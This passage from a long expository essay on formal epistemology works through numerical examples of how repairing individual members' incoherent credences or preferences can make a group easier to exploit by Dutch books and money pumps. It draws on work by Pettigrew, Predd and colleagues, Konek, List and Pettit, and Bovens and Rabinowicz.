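If people start with identical credences and repair them by the same method, they stay identical and their exposure falls to zero. Their exposure can rise if they start with different credences or use different methods. An example from De Bona and Staffel shows this, although it concerns updating rather than groups. Jane and Clara have the same incoherent credences but different plans for updating them. Both have credence 0.4 in "*A* and *B*", 0.4 in "*B* but not *A*", 0.9 in *B* and 0.1 in not-*B*. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.1, so a bookie can make 0.10 from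 each woman, or 0.20 in all. They then learn that *B* is true. Jane moves to 0.5 in *A* and 0.5 in not-*A*, and Clara moves to 0.3 and 0.7. Both are now coherent, but the bookie can sell Jane a ticket on *A* for 0.50 and buy one from Clara for 0.30, then buy a ticket on not-*A* from Jane for 0.50 and sell one to Clara for 0.70. This gives him a sure profit of 0.40, twice what he could make before.

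De Bona and Staffel think Jane's plan is better because it fits the credences she started with. They recommend that an incoherent person choose a plan that adds as little as possible to her possible sure loss. Clara's plan adds to that loss and Jane's doesn't, so Clara would have rejected hers if she had followed the advice. But any credence in *A* from 4/9 to 5/9 adds nothing, so two people could both follow the advice and end up at opposite ends of that range. Their exposure would then be 2/9, or about 0.22, slightly more than the 0.20 they started with.

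### When the repairs are as small as possible

A natural rule for repairing incoherent credences is to change them as little as possible, but there is more than one way to measure a change. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares two methods using two influenza experts, Amira and Benito. Amira has credence 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 and 0.1 that it won't. Benito has credences of 0.2 and 0.6. Pettigrew wants to combine their incoherent credences into one coherent opinion, perhaps for a World Health Organization report.

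*Least-squares repair* moves a person to the coherent point nearest to her in straight-line distance. When exactly one of the listed propositions must be true, it adds the same amount to every credence, or subtracts the same amount from every credence if none would fall below zero. Amira's credences add up to 0.6, so she adds 0.2 to each. *Normalising* multiplies every credence by the same factor, so Amira divides hers by 0.6. This also gives the nearest coherent point, but as measured by the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory.

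| | Original | Least-squares repair | Normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.83, 0.17 |
| Benito | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Group exposure | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.17 |

Before any repair, the bookie profits most by having Amira bet on a 2019 pandemic and Benito bet against it. He sells Amira a ticket on the pandemic for 0.50 and buys one from Benito for 0.20. He also sells Benito a ticket on no pandemic for 0.60 and buys one from Amira for 0.10. The payouts cancel, so he keeps 0.80. Least-squares repair leaves this profit unchanged, and normalising raises it by almost half.

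Least-squares repair and normalising both change Amira's credences by 0.4 in total and Benito's by 0.2, which is the least that any repair could change them. They differ in how they distribute that change. Amira's two prices for the pandemic are 0.5 and 0.9. Least-squares repair puts her halfway between them, at 0.7, while normalising puts her close to 0.9. Benito's prices are 0.2 and 0.4, and normalising leaves him near 0.2. Pettigrew notes that normalising gives more opinionated results than least squares when someone's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to less than 1, and less opinionated results when they add up to more than 1.

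For a single yes-or-no question, least-squares repair never raises exposure, however many members the group has. It replaces each member's two prices with their midpoint. For any probability *q* the group is measured against, twice the distance from *q* to the midpoint is at most the sum of the distances from *q* to the two original prices. No member's contribution to the exposure goes up, so the total can't go up.

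With three possible outcomes, that guarantee fails. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race. Ruth has credences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 in the three horses, and Sam has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Sam is coherent, but Ruth's credences add up to 1.3. The bookie sells her all three tickets for 1.30, pays out 1, and keeps 0.30. This is the group's entire exposure, because Sam's credences are coherent and Ruth's differ from them by a total of 0.3.

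Ruth now makes a least-squares repair. She takes 0.1 off each credence and ends up with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Sam does nothing.

| Horse | Ruth | Sam | The bookie's trades | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | Sells to Ruth, buys from Sam | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | Buys from Ruth, sells to Sam | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.4 | Buys from Ruth, sells to Sam | 0.10 |

Exposure has risen from 0.30 to 0.40. Ruth and Sam used to disagree only about the first horse. Ruth's repair spread the correction over all three horses, which narrowed the gap on the first by 0.1 but opened a gap of 0.1 on each of the other two. Normalising would also have raised their exposure, but only to about 0.32.

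The increase in exposure grows with the number of outcomes. Suppose Sam has credence 0.1 in each of ten horses, and Ruth has the same credences except for 0.2 in the first horse. Their exposure is 0.10. Ruth then makes her credences coherent by least squares, which lowers each one by 0.01. She is now 0.09 above Sam on the first horse and 0.01 below him on each of the other nine, so their exposure rises to 0.18.

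With *n* horses in examples like this, the repair multiplies exposure by 2(1 − 1/*n*). This factor is 1 with two horses and 4/3 with three, and it approaches 2 as *n* grows. It can't exceed 2 if every member changes her credences by the smallest possible total. Exposure is a Manhattan distance, so it can rise by no more than the total change in the group's credences. The smallest repairs change each member's credences by exactly what the bookie could have made from her alone, and those amounts can't add up to more than the group's original exposure.

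Ruth can reach that worst case with only three horses. If she decides that she had overrated the third horse and lowers her credence in it from 0.4 to 0.1, she becomes coherent at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This changes her credences by 0.3, the minimum needed for coherence. The bookie now makes 0.30 from her disagreement with Sam over the first horse and another 0.30 from their disagreement over the third. If she had instead lowered her credence in the first horse from 0.6 to 0.3, she would have matched Sam exactly and the bookie would have made nothing. The two repairs are equally small, and Ruth can't tell which is better for the group without knowing Sam's credences.

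### A measure that cannot rise

Exposure adds up the absolute differences between the members' credences and the best shared set of credences. If we add up the squares of those differences instead, least-squares repair can never make a group worse. In symbols, let *c*ᵢ be the credences of member *i*, and define the group's squared incoherence as

*D*(*c*) = min over *q* of Σ |*q* − *c*ᵢ|².

Here *q* is a single probability function, and for each member we look only at the propositions she has an opinion on. *Should we agree?* sums the members' distances in the same way in its appendix, including when members have opinions on different propositions.

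Now let each member move to *r*ᵢ, the coherent point nearest to her. For any coherent *q*,

|*q* − *r*ᵢ|² ≤ |*q* − *c*ᵢ|² − |*r*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|².

The inequality follows from the triangle with corners *c*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ and *q*. The angle at *r*ᵢ is at least a right angle. If it were smaller, a short step from *r*ᵢ towards *q* would reach a coherent point closer to *c*ᵢ, but *r*ᵢ is already the nearest coherent point to *c*ᵢ. When the angle is exactly a right angle, Pythagoras's theorem gives equality, and a wider angle makes the side opposite it longer, so the inequality still holds.

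Adding the inequality up over all members gives

Σ |*q* − *r*ᵢ|² ≤ Σ |*q* − *c*ᵢ|² − Σ |*r*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|².

Choose *q* to be the best shared probability function for the *original* credences. The first sum on the right is then *D*(*c*). The sum on the left is at least *D*(*r*), because some other *q* may suit the repaired credences even better. Therefore

*D*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*c*) − Σ |*r*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|².

So the group's squared incoherence falls by at least the sum of the squared distances its members moved. The argument also works if only some members repair their credences, because the two sides of the inequality are equal for any member whose credences don't change.

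In the three-horse race, the best shared credences are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, both before and after Ruth's repair. Before the repair, Ruth contributes 0.045 to the squared incoherence and Sam contributes 0.015, for a total of 0.06. Afterwards each contributes 0.015, for a total of 0.03. Ruth moved by 0.1 on each of three credences, a squared distance of 0.03, which accounts for the whole fall. Her repair has halved the group's squared incoherence but raised the other measure of its incoherence by a third.

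The measures disagree because squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones, and Ruth's repair replaced one large difference with three smaller ones. They also correspond to different limits on the bookie's stakes. The square root of *D* is his largest sure profit when his squared stakes are limited.

| Limit on the bookie | Before Ruth's repair | After |
|---|---|---|
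| Stakes sum to 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Squared stakes sum to 1 | 0.245 | 0.173 |
| Each stake at most 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A bookie short of capital would concentrate on the first horse, where Ruth and Sam disagree most, and her repair reduces his profit. A bookie who can trade a full ticket with each of them on every horse gains from the repair. The theorem protects the group only against a bookie limited as in the middle row.

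It holds for many other measures as long as we use the same one throughout. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the triangle inequality above for every *Bregman divergence*. To build one, take a smooth bowl-shaped function Φ and draw the flat surface that touches it at *x*. The divergence *d*(*y*, *x*) is the height of Φ above that surface at *y*:

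*d*(*y*, *x*) = Φ(*y*) − Φ(*x*) − ∇Φ(*x*) · (*y* − *x*).

If Φ is the sum of the squares of the coordinates, *d* is squared distance. Other choices of Φ give other divergences, including the Kullback–Leibler one behind normalising. The proof has the same idea as the argument about the triangle. If *r* is the coherent point with the smallest divergence *d*(*r*, *c*), a short step from *r* towards any other coherent point *q* can't reduce the divergence. Writing this out with derivatives gives

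*d*(*q*, *r*) ≤ *d*(*q*, *c*) − *d*(*r*, *c*).

Summing over the members then works as before. The order of the arguments matters because most divergences are not symmetric. The repair and the group's incoherence must both use the divergence from the coherent point to the member's credences.

A group's incoherence is guaranteed to fall only if the group repairs its credences by the same measure it uses to measure its incoherence. When Amira and Benito repair theirs by least squares, their squared incoherence falls from 0.26 to 0.16, as the theorem requires. If they normalise instead, it *rises* to 0.34, although their incoherence by the Kullback–Leibler measure, which goes with normalising, falls from 0.56 to 0.42.

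Exposure uses absolute differences, which are not a Bregman divergence. Predd and colleagues, who were interested in scoring forecasts, give an example of the problem with absolute differences. A forecaster has credence 0.6 in an event, and her penalty is the absolute difference between the number she announces and the truth, which is 1 or 0. She expects a penalty of 0.48 if she announces 0.6 but only 0.47 if she announces 0.65, so the rule rewards her for misstating her credence. With squared differences, she minimizes her expected penalty by announcing her actual credence. Rules with that property are called proper, and each continuous proper rule corresponds to a Bregman divergence.

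Predd and colleagues use the inequality to show that, for any such rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty however things turn out. Ruth's repair is an example. If we score her by squared differences, her penalty falls by 0.03 whichever horse wins (from 0.41 to 0.38 for the first, from 1.01 to 0.98 for the second, and from 0.81 to 0.78 for the third). Sam's penalty doesn't change, so the repair is certain to make the pair more accurate in total, but it also lets the bookie take more of their money. Someone who values accuracy for its own sake should still want Ruth to make it.

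### Groups that bet on their average

So far the bookie has traded with each member separately. A group could instead average its members' credences and let the bookie trade only at the average prices. Making members more coherent can make this group easier to exploit too, but for a different reason.

In the rain example, suppose Ruth has credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain, while Sam has 0.4 in both. Both are incoherent, but in opposite directions. Their average is 0.5 for each proposition, which is coherent, so a bookie who has to trade at those prices can't guarantee a profit. Now suppose Ruth becomes coherent by changing both her credences to 0.5, while Sam keeps his. The average falls to 0.45 for each proposition. The bookie buys both tickets from the group for 0.90 and collects 1 whether or not it rains. The group has a sure loss of 0.10 because Ruth's error no longer cancels out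 Sam's.

If the bookie had traded with Ruth and Sam separately, the same repair would have cut their exposure from 0.40 to 0.20, so whether it does harm depends on how the group bets.

This trouble arises only when some members are still incoherent. If Sam also moves to 0.5 and 0.5, the average is coherent again. The average of any number of coherent sets of credences is coherent, because it's still a weighted average of possible worlds. Pettigrew proves the stronger result that, for least-squares repair, repairing every member and then averaging gives the same credences as averaging and then repairing.

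Suppose Amira's opinion gets a weight of 0.4 and Benito's gets 0.6. Their original credences average to 0.32 for a 2019 pandemic and 0.40 against. Those add up to 0.72, so least-squares repair adds 0.14 to each and gives 0.46 and 0.54. Repairing their credences first gives Amira 0.70 and Benito 0.30 for the pandemic, and the weighted average of those is also 0.46. With normalising and ordinary averages, the order matters. If Amira and Benito normalise first, the average for the pandemic is about 0.48, but normalising their original average gives about 0.44.

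A partial repair doesn't always do harm, either. Amira's and Benito's credences both add up to less than 1, so their errors don't cancel. If only Amira makes a least-squares repair, the sure loss on their average falls from 0.28 to 0.12. A repair hurts a group that bets on its average only if it removes an error that was offsetting somebody else's. Even then, the sure loss on an equal-weighted average can't exceed the average of the members' own sure losses. After Ruth's repair, her sure loss is 0 and Sam's is 0.20, so the group's sure loss of 0.10 is the most it could be.

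### A person who belongs to several groups

The most similar published example concerns coherence over time. Easwaran and Stern describe Angela, who is a chemist, a Lutheran and the leader of her political party. If she updates her credences by the standard rule as she moves between church, the laboratory and the German parliament, she is perfectly consistent over time. But her church, her scientific colleagues and her party disagree with one another about various things, so if she is consistent, she will disagree with most of them. Her membership makes each group she disagrees with less coherent.

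She could instead lean towards each group's opinion while she is with it. Easwaran and Stern suggest that, depending on how we measure the total, this might lower the total incoherence across her church, her laboratory, her party and her own life over time. They illustrate the idea with diagrams rather than numbers.

A numerical example shows how much depends on the measure. Suppose each group consists of Angela and one colleague, and they all have opinions about a single proposition. Angela learns nothing new about it as she moves between groups. Her colleague in church has credence 0.2, the one in the laboratory has 0.5, and the one at the party has 0.8. We treat Angela's credences in the three places as if they belonged to three different people, so that a bookie who knows her habits can trade with her in each place.

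| Angela's credence in church, laboratory, party | Exposure of the three groups | Her own exposure over time | Total exposure | Total squared incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Easwaran and Stern's suggestion is right under the squared measure. Angela does better by moving slightly towards each group than by being perfectly consistent or perfectly agreeable. How far she moves makes no difference under the exposure measure, because each step towards a colleague reduces that group's exposure by exactly as much as it increases her own exposure over time.

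An individual group can still become easier to exploit when one of its members becomes more coherent. If Angela starts out agreeing with everybody and then becomes consistent at 0.5, her own exposure falls from 0.60 to zero, but her church's and her party's each rise from zero to 0.30.

Easwaran and Stern think changing one's opinion to suit the people one is with may sometimes be defensible. They imagine a Miami politician who approves a community centre on the seafront, which makes sense only if the beach will be safe for decades, but also campaigns for national flood insurance as an urgent need, which makes sense only if the sea is rising. He works with different people on each project, and both projects may do good, so his inconsistency may be the best compromise open to him. Easwaran and Stern don't say how someone like Angela should weigh her own consistency against her groups' coherence.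 They doubt that the groups could solve the problem for her by agreeing with one another, because her church and her party have few interests in common and no easy way to coordinate.

### Coherence and good decisions

Two ways of repairing incoherent credences can leave a person equally hard to exploit but not equally good at making decisions. In Konek's example, Joshua knows that his coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails, which is correct for heads but much too low for tails.

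Joshua can become coherent by moving both credences to 0.5, the nearest coherent point, or by raising only his credence in tails to 0.8, which matches the known chances. If he stops halfway, he has 0.35 in each on the first route, and 0.2 in heads and 0.5 in tails on the second. Both pairs add up to 0.7, so a bookie can make 0.30 from either, half of the original 0.60. But given the known chances, the second pair is much better. Its expected penalty by squared differences is 0.41, compared with 0.545 for the first, and Konek shows that every proper scoring rule ranks them the same way.

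This is because every choice between two options that depends on how the coin lands has a threshold credence at which the preferred option changes, like the 1/3 at which Joshua would switch to the worse option in the earlier example. Moving a credence straight towards the known chance can only take him from the wrong side of a threshold to the right side, whereas raising his credence in heads from 0.2 towards 0.5 can only do the reverse. Konek compares slightly incoherent credences of 0.2 and 0.794 with perfectly coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5. In every choice between two options, acting on the incoherent pair is at least as good given the chances, and sometimes better.

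Konek still finds practical value in coherence. He measures how well credences guide action by how far the choices they recommend fall short of the best available, averaged over all the two-option decisions a person might face. This measure is a proper scoring rule, so by the theorem of Predd and colleagues, anyone with incoherent credences has some coherent alternative that would guide her better however things turned out. He also shows that some small step towards coherence is certain to improve both guidance and accuracy, provided that the scoring rules for the two are similar enough. That condition fails for one pair of standard rules, which leave someone with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in a proposition and its negation no step that is sure to improve both. Konek proves the result only for a single proposition and its negation, and he admits that he has no full defence of the similarity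 condition.

Suppose two people are both in Joshua's position. Their exposure is 1.20. It falls to zero if both move to 0.5 and 0.5 or if both move to 0.2 and 0.8, though they will decide well only in the second case. If one moves to 0.5 and 0.5 while the other moves to 0.2 and 0.8, their exposure is 0.60. The bookie can profit from this mixed pair but not from the pair who both chose 0.5, even though one member of the mixed pair uses the chances correctly and neither member of the other pair does.

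## Does the same happen with preferences and majority votes?

A group that decides by majority vote can also become exploitable when one of its members becomes consistent. A person's preferences are consistent if they form a ranking, so that anyone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*. Nobody can run a money pump on someone with a ranking, because each trade she accepts gets her something she ranks higher. But a majority's preferences can form a cycle even when every member has a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet published the first example in 1785.

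Suppose Nora, Owen and Pia jointly own holiday cottage *A* and could exchange it for *B* or *C*. Nora ranks the cottages *A*, *B*, *C*, Owen ranks them *B*, *C*, *A*, and Pia ranks them *C*, *A*, *B*. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives these three rankings, which are due to Condorcet. A broker offers the friends one swap at a time and charges $300 for each, which they split equally. They accept any swap a majority wants.

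| Swap | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| *A* for *C* | Owen, Pia | Nora |
| *C* for *B* | Nora, Owen | Pia |
| *B* for *A* | Nora, Pia | Owen |

After three swaps they have their old cottage back and $900 less. Each friend voted for two of the swaps, which each moved them up one place in their own ranking, and against the third, which moved them down two. All three would rather have kept *A* and the money, and the broker can now offer the same swaps again.

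### A repair that creates a cycle

Everyone in that example was consistent from the start. In the next one, a group of five voters is safe until its only inconsistent member makes her preferences consistent. Two voters rank the options *B*, *C*, *A*, one ranks them *A*, *B*, *C*, and one ranks them *C*, *A*, *B*. The fifth voter's preferences form a cycle, since she prefers *B* to *A*, *A* to *C* and *C* to *B*.

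| Voter | *A* or *B*? | *B* or *C*? | *C* or *A*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *B* | *B* | *C* |
| Second | *B* | *B* | *C* |
| Third | *A* | *B* | *A* |
| Fourth | *A* | *C* | *C* |
| Fifth, before repair | *B* | *C* | *A* |
| **Majority before** | ***B*, 3 to 2** | ***B*, 3 to 2** | ***C*, 3 to 2** |
| Fifth, after repair | *A* | *C* | *A* |
| **Majority after** | ***A*, 3 to 2** | ***B*, 3 to 2** | ***C*, 3 to 2** |

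Before the repair, an outsider could money-pump the fifth voter on her own but not the group. The majority ranks *B* first, *C* second and *A* third, so once the group has *B*, no majority will pay to exchange it.

The fifth voter then reverses one preference and favours *A* over *B*, which gives her the consistent ranking *A*, *C*, *B*. Her reversal changes the result of only one vote, but the majority now prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. If the group starts with *A*, an outsider can charge it for a swap to *C*, another to *B* and a third back to *A*. The fifth voter opposes the first two swaps but has to pay her share of all three fees.

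She could have made either of two other repairs that were just as small. If she had decided she preferred *C* to *A*, she would have ranked the options *C*, *B*, *A*, and *C* would have beaten *A* by 4 to 1. If she had decided she preferred *B* to *C*, she would have ranked them *B*, *A*, *C*, and *B* would have beaten *C* by 4 to 1. Either way, the majority would have kept its ranking of *B*, *C*, *A*. As with credences, she can't tell which repair is safe for the group without knowing what the others think. But unlike a group that averages its members' credences, a group that votes by majority isn't safe even when all its members are coherent.

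### How often to expect a cycle

*An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) tabulates the probability that one option beats every other when each voter picks a ranking at random. With three options and an odd number of voters, the majority preferences form a cycle whenever no option beats both others, so the figures below for consistent voters follow from that table. The inconsistent voters toss a separate coin for each pair of options.

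| Number of voters | Chance of a cycle, consistent voters | Chance of a cycle, inconsistent voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 25% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 25% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 25% |

If every voter tosses coins, the majority's three verdicts are also like three independent coin tosses. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, which gives the 25%.

Mossel's formula gives the chance of a cycle in both columns. The majority scores +1 for yes or −1 for no on each of three questions: whether *A* beats *B*, whether *B* beats *C*, and whether *C* beats *A*. There is a cycle when all three scores are the same. If *m* is the average product of two of these scores, the chance of a cycle is (1 + 3*m*)/4. With coin tosses *m* is 0, so the chance is 1/4. With rankings *m* is negative, because a voter who says yes to two of the questions must say no to the third. The average product is −1/3 for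 a single voter with a random ranking and about −0.22 for the majority in a very large electorate, where the chance of a cycle is therefore 8.8%.

Consistent members make a cycle much less likely overall, and the five-voter example is unusual. Suppose four of the five voters each have one of the six possible rankings, which allows 1,296 combinations, and the fifth has the cyclic preferences above. The majority has a cycle in 288 of the combinations, or 22%. If the fifth voter reverses her preference between *A* and *B*, she removes a cycle in 210 combinations and creates one in 12. Those 12 all have the same rankings among the other four voters as the example, and differ only in which voter has which ranking.

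Cycles become more likely as options are added. Harrison-Trainor's figures imply that with ten options and very many voters, there is a 49% chance that no option beats all the others if every ranking is equally popular. If opinion leans even slightly one way, the chance of a cycle usually falls towards zero as the electorate grows, although with some leanings it rises towards certainty.

### Yes-or-no judgments

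Majorities can also contradict themselves about matters of fact. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. By law the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
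| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 2 to 1** | **Yes, 2 to 1** | **No, 2 to 1** |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but majority votes find that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. If the court votes only on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from them, he loses. If it votes only on liability, he wins. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows the majority on every question risks contradicting itself, so to be sure of staying consistent it must sometimes overrule the majority.

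A majority may accept each premise even though nobody accepts the conclusion. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each premise has majority support: the danger is serious, the device would work, and the employees can bear the loss. All three employees still vote against the sacrifice, because each rejects one of the premises.

Repairing one judge's inconsistency can also create this kind of contradiction. Suppose Judge 1 had at first found a valid contract and no breach but still held the defendant liable. That is a legal error, but the majority would have answered yes to all three questions, which is consistent. If the judge corrects the error by changing the liability verdict to no, the majority contradicts itself. If the judge is instead persuaded that there was a breach, the majority remains consistent.

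The contradiction would cost the three people money if they decided on bets by majority vote. If they are all nearly certain of their answers, a bookie can sell the group a ticket on a valid contract and a ticket on a breach for 0.90 each, and buy from it a ticket on both being true for 0.10. Each bet passes by 2 to 1. The group has spent a net 1.70, and the three tickets together pay it at most 1, so it loses at least 0.70.

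Other voting rules don't remove the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and still turn every set of consistent individual judgments into consistent group judgments. Kenneth Arrow's theorem is the corresponding result for rankings. In Mossel's version, if voters rank the options and the group uses the same rule to choose between each pair, the rule can avoid ever producing a cycle only by always following one particular voter or always doing the opposite.

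### Foresight

Nora, Owen and Pia lost $900 because they voted on each swap as if it were the last. Suppose they know that the broker will make three offers, and they also know one another's rankings. They can then work backward from the last offer, as Gustafsson does for a single person with cyclic preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments*:

1. If they have *B* when the third offer comes, they will pay to get *A* back, because Nora and Pia prefer *A* to *B*.
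2. At the second offer, then, the real choice is between keeping *C* and ending up with *A* after paying three fees. Owen and Pia prefer *C*, so the group refuses.
3. At the first offer, the choice is between keeping *A* and paying one fee for *C*. Owen and Pia accept.

So the friends pay for one swap, which a majority wanted at that price, and the pump stops. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump. But foresight is harder for groups than for individuals, because members often don't know each other's rankings. A broker who has privately asked each member for their ranking may be able to pump the group simply because he is better informed.

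A cleverer series of offers can still exploit people who look ahead. The pump in *Money pump with foresight* (2000) depends on an exploiter who persists when the victim refuses. Gustafsson prefers one in which the victim pays at the start, and it works just as well on the three friends. The broker first offers to go away if they pay him a small fee, leaving them with *A*. If they refuse, he will offer to swap *A* for *B* for free and then go away. If they refuse that too, he will offer to swap *A* for *C*, also for free.

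| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse | Majority for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | *C* | *A* | Owen, Pia |
| Second | *B* | *C*, from the third offer | Nora, Owen |
| First | *A* minus the fee | *B*, from the second offer | Nora, Pia |

They pay to keep *A*, though every one of them would prefer to refuse all three offers and keep it for nothing. Nora knows that if they refuse the first offer, she will end up with *B*, so it makes sense for her to vote to pay. The same is true of Pia, who likes *B* least.

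The friends could try to escape by binding themselves in advance to keep *A*. All three would vote for that if the only alternative were to pay. But Owen and Pia would prefer a motion to bind the group to *C*, which would win by majority, so the possible commitments form a cycle too. Schwartz makes the general point in *Cycles and Social Choice* that when majority preferences form a cycle, some voters always have the power to reject what the group has chosen and replace it with something they like more.

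### Who sets the agenda

The broker's power comes from deciding what the group votes on and when. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) study a chair with this power over a legislature whose members all look ahead. She makes a proposal, the members vote between it and the current policy, and she can then choose her next proposal based on the result.

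Their example has four policies, which the chair ranks *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*. The first voter ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, the second *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and the third *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. The current policy is *z*. Over three rounds of voting, the chair proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and all three pass. In the first round, the voters can see that accepting *y* will eventually lead to *w* and rejecting it to *x*. The first and third voters prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote for *y*. The legislature ends up with *w*, although all three voters prefer *z*, the policy they started with.

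Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair always gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. But she needs a deadline, because in earlier models without one, the members could always reconsider, which severely limited the chair's power.

In the same example, a fixed agenda limits the chair to *x* at best. How much it protects a group in general depends on the voting procedure. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, distinguishes two kinds of agenda. Legislatures in the English-speaking world mostly use amendment agendas, in which the winner of each vote faces the next option. Parliaments in continental Europe more often use successive agendas, in which members vote on one option at a time and stop as soon as one passes.

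The broker's last series of offers is a successive agenda, with "pay and keep *A*" first on the list, so fixing the agenda in advance doesn't help the friends. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, show that whoever orders a successive agenda can reach every outcome available under an amendment agenda and sometimes others. If one option beats all the rest, the order makes no difference under either procedure.

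With a fixed amendment agenda, members who look ahead can't end up with something that all of them like less than what they had. Ali and colleagues cite a 1984 result of Shepsle and Weingast that such an agenda never leads to an option that the starting option *covers*. One option covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every option that beats it also beats the other. Keeping *A* for free covers paying for *A*, because everyone prefers it and anyone who prefers some third option to keeping *A* must also prefer that option to paying for *A*. That last step requires each member to have a ranking, so here the members' consistency does protect the group.

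### Larger majorities

Another defence is to require more than a simple majority. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, look for voting rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, respect unanimity, and never produce a cycle that would make the group a money pump. When there are three options and some members oppose a swap, such a rule can accept it only if more than two-thirds of those with a preference support it.

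If nobody is indifferent, a member with a ranking must oppose at least one swap in any cycle, because she can't keep moving up her ranking and return to where she started. In a cycle of three swaps, a third or more of the members must therefore oppose the same swap, and a rule that requires more than two-thirds support will block it.

In the five-voter example, a swap would need four votes, so none of the 3-to-2 majorities could carry one. Nora, Owen and Pia would need to be unanimous. This protection also relies on consistent members, because if all five voters had the same cyclic preferences, every swap would pass unanimously, whatever the threshold. Such a high threshold will also often leave the group stuck with whatever it already has. With ten options, the required majority rises to more than nine-tenths, and when there are at least as many options as voters, a single objection can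 block a change.

### Who pays the fees

Somebody also has to pay the broker, and a member who stands to lose from a swap has a reason to stop it. If only a swap's two supporters paid, they would pay $150 each. Each friend supports two of the three swaps, so each would still lose $300 per round.

Bargaining might help. Suppose each place in a friend's ranking is worth $1,000 to them. The swap from *A* to *C* would cost Nora $2,100, including her share of the fee, while Owen and Pia would each gain $900. Nora could pay Owen $1,000 to vote against it, and both of them would be better off than if the swap went through. If Pia made Owen a counteroffer, Nora could outbid her, since Nora would lose $2,100 from the swap and the other two would gain only $1,800 between them. The $300 difference is the broker's fee, so the friends can gain by keeping him out as long as they can make deals freely with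 one another.

If the chair controls the agenda and can write payments into the proposals, she can make an offer attractive to a majority by paying its members with money taken from everyone else. Ali and colleagues show that adding such payments to any choice gives the chair her favourite outcome under simple majority rule, and that three rounds of voting are enough.

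## Can people who share goals and starting beliefs still be exploited?

People who share goals and starting beliefs can be certain to lose money if each of them prices bets by her own credence and ignores the others. They can avoid the loss by thinking about what the others will do. The groups in the earlier examples were easier to exploit because Christensen's couple already disagreed about rain and the three cottage owners wanted different things. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz looked for a group that shared both goals and starting beliefs and was still sure to lose, and for some years they thought they had found one.

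### The Story of the Hats

The example is based on a puzzle that Todd Ebert posed in 1998. Three players each wear a hat, black or white with equal chances, and each can see the other two hats but not her own. Each must guess her own hat's colour or pass. They win a prize if at least one guess is right and none is wrong, and they may agree on a plan beforehand. Their best plan is for each player to guess the opposite colour if she sees two hats of the same colour, and to pass otherwise. They then win unless all three hats match, so their chance of winning is three in four.

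Rabinowicz suggested in an email in 2001 that a bookie could use the hats to exploit a group. In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) imagine that Alice, Barbara and Carol share a fund, which all three want to make as large as possible. Each can bet from it without asking the others. In the dark, each puts on a hat whose colour depends on the toss of a fair coin. Then the lights go on, and each sees the other two hats. All three know these rules and know that the others know them too.

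Let *A* be the proposition that not all the hats match. It is true in six of the eight equally likely hat combinations, so in the dark everyone has credence 3/4 in it. When the lights go on, somebody always sees two matching hats. If *A* is true, exactly one person does, and the other two become certain of *A* because they see one hat of each colour. If *A* is false, all three see matching hats. For anyone who sees matching hats, *A* is true if and only if her own hat is the other colour, so her credence in *A* falls to 1/2.

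In the dark, the bookie offers to sell the group a single bet that pays $4 if *A* is true, for $3. After the lights go on, he offers to buy one such bet for $2, picking a seller at random if several people volunteer. A price of $3 is fair at a credence of 3/4, and $2 is fair at 1/2, so it seems he will always find both a buyer and a seller. The payouts on the two bets cancel, and he keeps $1.

None of the three women made a mistake about the hats. They started with the same credences, learned different things and updated correctly. They also aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, where people do badly as a group because each pursues her own advantage. The bookie could even make both trades at the same time, by selling the $3 bet to a fourth member, Diana, who can't see any hats, while buying from one of the other three.

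### Group-Reflection

The bets are a group version of a Dutch book that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published in 1984. His target was anyone who breaks a rule called Reflection. If *P* gives your credences now and *P*′ gives your credences at some later time, the rule is:

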